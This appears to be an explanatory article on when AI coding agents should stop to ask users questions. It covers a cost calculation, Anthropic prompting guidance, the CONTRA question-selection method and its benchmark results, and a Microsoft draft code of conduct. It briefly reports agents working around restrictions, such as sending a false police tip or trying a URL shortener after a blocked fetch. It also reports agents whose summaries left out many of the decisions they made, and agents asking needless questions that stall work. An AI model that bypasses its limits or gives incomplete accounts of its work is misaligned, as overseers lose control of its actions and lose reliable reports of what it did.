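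Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. The categories describe what Claude did, not what its prompts included about users, so they are not evidence that a rule against asking caused these cases. A model could work around a restriction under almost any prompt.

They are still good examples of when an agent should stop. An employee who found that some data cost money would normally ask whether to pay, look elsewhere or do without. The police tip didn't need a question, since the model can't have seen anyone in the area. In its September assessment of the more serious incidents, Anthropic notes that in some cases models "attempted to stop the task".

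### What a question is worth

Most questions are about smaller matters, and a rough calculation is enough to decide whether to ask them. An agent should ask when

p × C > A

Here p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, C is the loss from a wrong guess, and A is the loss from asking. The rule assumes that the user knows the answer. A question with only a 50% chance of settling the matter is worth half as much.

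In the export ticket from earlier, the agent has found the format 2026-03-04 elsewhere in the code. Suppose there is a 30% chance that this format is wrong for the exports, and that correcting it later would take an hour. Guessing then leads to an average of 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes of correction. If the user is at the keyboard and needs five minutes to answer, the agent should ask, even if the chance of a mistake is only 10%. Asking takes less time on average whenever that chance is above 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%.

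Now suppose the user starts a two-hour job at 6 p.m., goes home and will be back at 9 a.m. If the agent stops at the start to ask a question, the user answers by 9:05 and has the export at 11:05 instead of 9:00. That 125-minute delay is about seven times the 18 minutes of expected rework from guessing, so the agent should guess.

The answer changes again if the agent is about to do something it can't undo. Suppose the job includes regenerating last month's exports, but someone has corrected the old files by hand and there is no backup. Redoing the corrections would take 100 hours. With a 30% chance of a mistake, going ahead would lose an average of 30 hours of work, so the agent should leave the files alone until the morning. It should wait even if the chance is 3%. If the user were at the keyboard, a question would be worth asking for any chance of ruining the files above 1 in 1,200. No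 model can judge its own reliability that finely, so the agent should just ask.

The agent could also copy the old files first, which would make an irreversible action reversible. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 occasionally makes "defensive git-branch backups" that nobody requested. Those may be clutter in ordinary coding, but here a backup would avoid a night's delay.

#### Where the calculation fails

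The least reliable number is p, the chance of a mistake, because the model has to estimate it. A model that confidently misreads the ticket will put p near zero and never ask. Elfeki and colleagues often saw this pattern in the GPT models on HiL-Bench.

The loss C can also fall on someone other than the user. If an agent sends a false tip, a detective may lose an afternoon while the user loses nothing. An agent that counted only its user's time would take too many risks of this kind.

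A also varies from question to question. Asking three questions in one message disrupts the user less than interrupting them three times. A user who has already answered eleven questions is unlikely to give the twelfth much thought.

For these reasons, prompts usually name the situations in which a model should stop, instead of asking it to estimate probabilities. The calculation is more useful to the person writing the prompt.

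### Stopping only at certain points

Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 includes a short "checkpoint" instruction. The model should pause for the user only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide. In those cases it should ask and end its turn. Crush's four exceptions to its ban on questions are similar. Anthropic says a brief instruction is enough because Fable 5 doesn't need a list of every case.

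The three situations fit the calculation well. A destructive action has a high C. A change of scope can waste most of the work if the guess is wrong. When only the user has the information, further searching won't lower p.

The last of these is the hardest for a model to recognise. If the ticket said "use the client's account number" and there wasn't one anywhere, it would be clear that the model had to ask. The need to ask about the date format is less obvious because the code contains a plausible answer.

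A longer instruction about scope in Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 contains a different test. The model should read ambiguity as a careful colleague would, make routine decisions itself, and "check in only when different readings would lead to materially different work". This sensibly keeps a model from asking about variable names, but "materially different results" would be a better test. The two date formats differ by a few characters of code, so a model could easily decide that the work is the same either way, even though an office that reads 03/04 as 3 April would get every such date wrong if the model chose the other format.

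The same instruction covers disagreement. If the model sees a real problem with the task, it should point this out once, briefly, then state its assumptions and carry on without waiting for the user to agree. If the user still wants the original task after reading the objection, the model should do all of it.

### Getting further before asking

When a question comes up partway through a task, Anthropic wants Fable 5.1 to first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer. Then it should normally make an assumption and state it. If a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless, it should instead deliver the work so far and end the message with the question.

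This makes a large difference overnight. Take the two-hour export job again, without the old files, and suppose that only ten minutes of it depend on the date format. The user returns at 9 a.m. and has a correct export at these times:

| What the agent does overnight | If 2026-03-04 is right | If it is wrong | Average, with a 30% chance of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the start and asks | 11:05 | 11:05 | 11:05 |
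| Guesses and doesn't mention it | 9:00 | 10:00 | 9:18 |
| Does the rest, then asks | 9:15 | 9:15 | 9:15 |
| Guesses, states the assumption and keeps the format easy to change | 9:00 | 9:15 | About 9:05 |

The numbers are invented, but the order should hold for many jobs like this one. Asking loses almost two hours less if the agent finishes the other work first. Stating the guess is better still, because the user usually has nothing to do and otherwise knows at once what to change. The second row also understates the harm of a silent guess, since it assumes that the user spots the mistake on arrival, and the files will go to London if they don't.

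The last option doesn't suit a choice that affects everything else, such as which database to use, or an action that can't be undone. If an agent deletes old files because it assumed the user wanted them gone, stating that assumption afterwards doesn't restore them.

#### Making sure the user sees the assumption

A stated assumption helps only if the user sees it. Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates during long stretches of tool use than Fable 5 did, and Anthropic warns that users may not see the ones it does write. By default, the API returns these updates as empty blocks, so a developer has to request the text and display it. An assumption stated only in an update could be lost, so the final message is a safer place for it.

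When that message follows a long unattended run, Anthropic also advises the model to begin with the outcome and then give the one or two things it needs from the user, "each explained as if new", because the user hasn't seen any of the work. A question such as "Keep ISO in the serializer?" may be clear to a model that has spent two hours in the code, but the user needs something more like "The export now writes 4 March as 2026-03-04. Does the London office need 04/03/2026?"

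An agent can also message the user without ending its turn. For long jobs, Anthropic recommends a tool called `send_to_user`. The model calls it with some text, the harness displays the text exactly as written, the tool returns a simple acknowledgement, and the model carries on. Anthropic suggests using it for progress updates with specific numbers, partial results, and replies to questions the user asked during the run.

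It returns an acknowledgement instead of an answer, so it isn't a question tool. A developer could still have the agent use it to state an assumption while the user has time to correct it, if the harness lets the user write back during the run. The agent would send "I'm using 2026-03-04 unless you tell me otherwise" and keep working. OpenAI has a tool designed to get replies, which lets GPT-6.2 ask questions without stopping work.

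Adding the tool isn't enough, though, because Anthropic found that Fable 5 rarely calls it unless the system prompt includes instructions for when to use it. The sample wording mentions partial results and direct answers but not assumptions, so a developer who wants to hear about assumptions would have to add them to the wording.

### Choosing questions by writing the program both ways

All these instructions leave the model to judge which gaps matter. A team at Peking University tried to test directly whether a gap matters. Their method, *CONTRA*, writes programs for two possible answers to a question and asks the question only if the programs behave differently. It needs no extra training.

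During discovery, the model lists as many questions about the request as it can. In each round, it generates some questions after seeing the existing list and others from the request alone, then merges duplicates. It stops after two consecutive rounds add no new questions, or at a fixed limit. It also writes two plausible answers to each question.

During qualification, the model discards questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour and questions that the request already answers, but it must cite the text that answers them. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, then runs all six on the same seven or more inputs. An answer's output on an input is stable if at least two of its three programs produce it. The question qualifies if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input.

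In the selection step, the model picks one of the remaining questions to ask, reads the user's answer and decides whether any of the others are still needed. It can ask up to five questions.

For the export ticket, the agent might consider asking whether dates should be day-first. The three day-first programs would write 4 March 2026 as 04/03/2026 and the other three would write 2026-03-04, so the agent would ask. It would not ask whether to store the format in a separate file, because the exports would look the same either way.

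*CONTRA* writes three programs per answer because models make mistakes. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, also looks for disagreement between programs, but it generates them all from the same request. If one of them has a bug, the disagreement looks like ambiguity, and the user gets a pointless question. *CONTRA* compares groups of programs written to differ in one answer, so a single bug is less likely to matter.

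#### Results

The team tested the method on ClarifyCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with known gaps and a list of the questions an agent should ask about them. They used 419 incomplete tasks and 80 complete ones. Precision, recall and F1 mean roughly what they do in Ask-F1, and a useless question about a complete task also lowers precision. The table averages the results for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

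| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| A second agent reviews that decision (Ask-or-Assume) | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

Without CONTRA, GPT-5.5 asked far too few questions. Of those it asked, 59% were on the list of necessary questions, but they covered only 15% of that list. With CONTRA, its questions covered 37% of the list, and the share of them that were on the list fell to 50%. CONTRA still missed most of the necessary questions with every model.

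The check on behaviour removes some good questions along with the bad ones. When the team left it out for GPT-5-mini, recall rose from 34.6% to 38.9%, but precision fell from 36.2% to 28.0%. The team acknowledges that finding no difference doesn't prove that two answers are equivalent. The check also only finds differences that show up in a program's output, so it would miss a large difference in what two libraries may cost next year if they give identical results today.

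The effect on the finished programs was much smaller. GPT-5.5 found more than twice as many of the right questions with CONTRA, but it passed the tests on only 64.6% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 62.5% when it decided for itself what to ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 57.3% with CONTRA and 56.1% without it. There were at most 419 tasks, so GPT-5.5 gained no more than nine and Gemini no more than five.

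The calculation above suggests a likely reason: p was low. If the missing detail has a conventional answer, a good model will usually guess it, and asking gains little. The tests may also have missed some of the details, or the models may have received the right answers to their questions and still written faulty programs. Asking helped far more on SWE-Clar, where agents could hardly guess what a client wanted. So the number of good questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how much those questions help.

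The method also takes a lot of computation, since every surviving question needs six programs. A faster version, CONTRA-Flash, checks a question only when the model is about to ask it, which removed 66–96% of the checks. F1 changed by less than two points for three of the models, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 50.5% to 35.7%, slightly below its score with Ask-or-Assume.

#### Reporting the guesses afterwards

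The team's plugin for Claude Code applies the same idea after the agent finishes. It lists the decisions the agent made that the user might want to change. One model extracts the decisions from the agent's report, and another reviews the request and the code changes without seeing that report. For an unresolved choice, the plugin can also write an alternative version of the code and a test that passes on one version and fails on the other.

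The team tested the plugin on 40 small changes from six Python projects, using Claude Opus 5. The results give reason for caution about relying on stated assumptions. Without the plugin, Claude Code's reports mentioned 70 decisions, but only two entries explained what the request had left open, what the agent had chosen and what else the user might have meant. With the plugin, 31 of 67 did. The independent review also found 116 decisions that the agent's report had left out, 44% of the total.

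The same model wrote the code and graded the reports, and nobody measured whether the reports helped a developer catch a mistake. Still, two out of 70 is so low that the grading would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. A prompt that says "state your assumptions" should probably specify what that statement must include.

In a demonstration, an agent was asked to "Add Brotli decoding support" to Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. (Brotli is a compression format.) The agent reported success. The plugin's review then found, among other things, that the change also advertised support for every other format the underlying library could handle, when the user might have wanted only Brotli, and that the project still accepted versions of that library too old for Brotli. The agent's work took 40 seconds and cost $0.47. The review added about 90 seconds and $0.17, and checking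 the first finding added another 15 seconds and $0.06. The review and check cost much less than five minutes of a user's time, and the user can read the list whenever they like.

### When a rule against asking is right

Models do ask needless questions. In another of the *CONTRA* tests, Claude Code and OpenHands both ran on the small open model Qwen3.8-27B and could ask up to five questions per task. OpenHands asked at least one question about 26 of the 80 complete tasks, where nothing was missing. Claude Code did so on four. If someone left those 80 tasks running overnight and every question stopped its task, OpenHands would have 26 unfinished jobs by morning for no reason at all. (Both harnesses also missed more than 90% of the questions they should have asked, so a model can easily ask too much and too little at once.)

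For a well-specified task that is easy to undo, the calculation supports a strict rule against asking. If there is a 2% chance of a mistake that takes ten minutes to fix, guessing loses an average of 12 seconds. Asking almost any question would take longer, even with the user in the room. A model is also less likely to misapply "don't ask" than a paragraph about materially different work. A team has good reason to use a strict rule if it has checked its tasks for missing information and runs them on copies that nobody depends on.

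The rule causes trouble when those conditions no longer hold. One remedy is to change the rule with the mode, as Gemini CLI does with separate instructions for interactive and non-interactive use. Another is to keep the general rule and list the exceptions the product needs, which Anthropic recommends for its reminder that the user isn't watching. A developer who needs certain confirmations should name them in a sentence directly after the reminder's opening, for example by saying that the model must stop before it overwrites anything in the exports folder.

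The user may also go home partway through a session and leave the agent running. With Fable 5.1, the harness shouldn't rewrite the system prompt when this happens, because the API may return an error or drop a block of the model's earlier thinking if anything before that block has changed. Anthropic recommends adding a new system message partway through the conversation instead.

#### Failing the task

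None of this helps an agent that has no one available to answer it and can't finish its task without breaking a restriction. A reasonable assumption won't give it access. If its prompt forbids questions and requires a finished task, the only option left is the kind of workaround that Anthropic reported in October.

Microsoft AI proposes a different rule for such cases in its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft for the company's own MAI models that it published for consultation on 14 September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft says a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and it ranks human control above finishing the task. An agent that can't reach a page with its fetch tool would therefore report the failure instead of trying a URL shortener.

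Microsoft hasn't used the draft in training yet. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide model development from 2027. So there is no evidence of how well a model would follow it, and benchmarks do little to reward following it. On SWE-bench and most OSWorld tasks, admitting failure gets no credit, while a workaround might pass.

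Even if an agent can't finish a task, its partial work can be useful to the user the next morning. Anthropic's scope instruction tells the model to complete all the other parts if one is blocked, and to say exactly what it left out and why. For example, an agent without permission to overwrite last month's exports would finish the new export, leave the old files unchanged, and tell the user which permission it needed.
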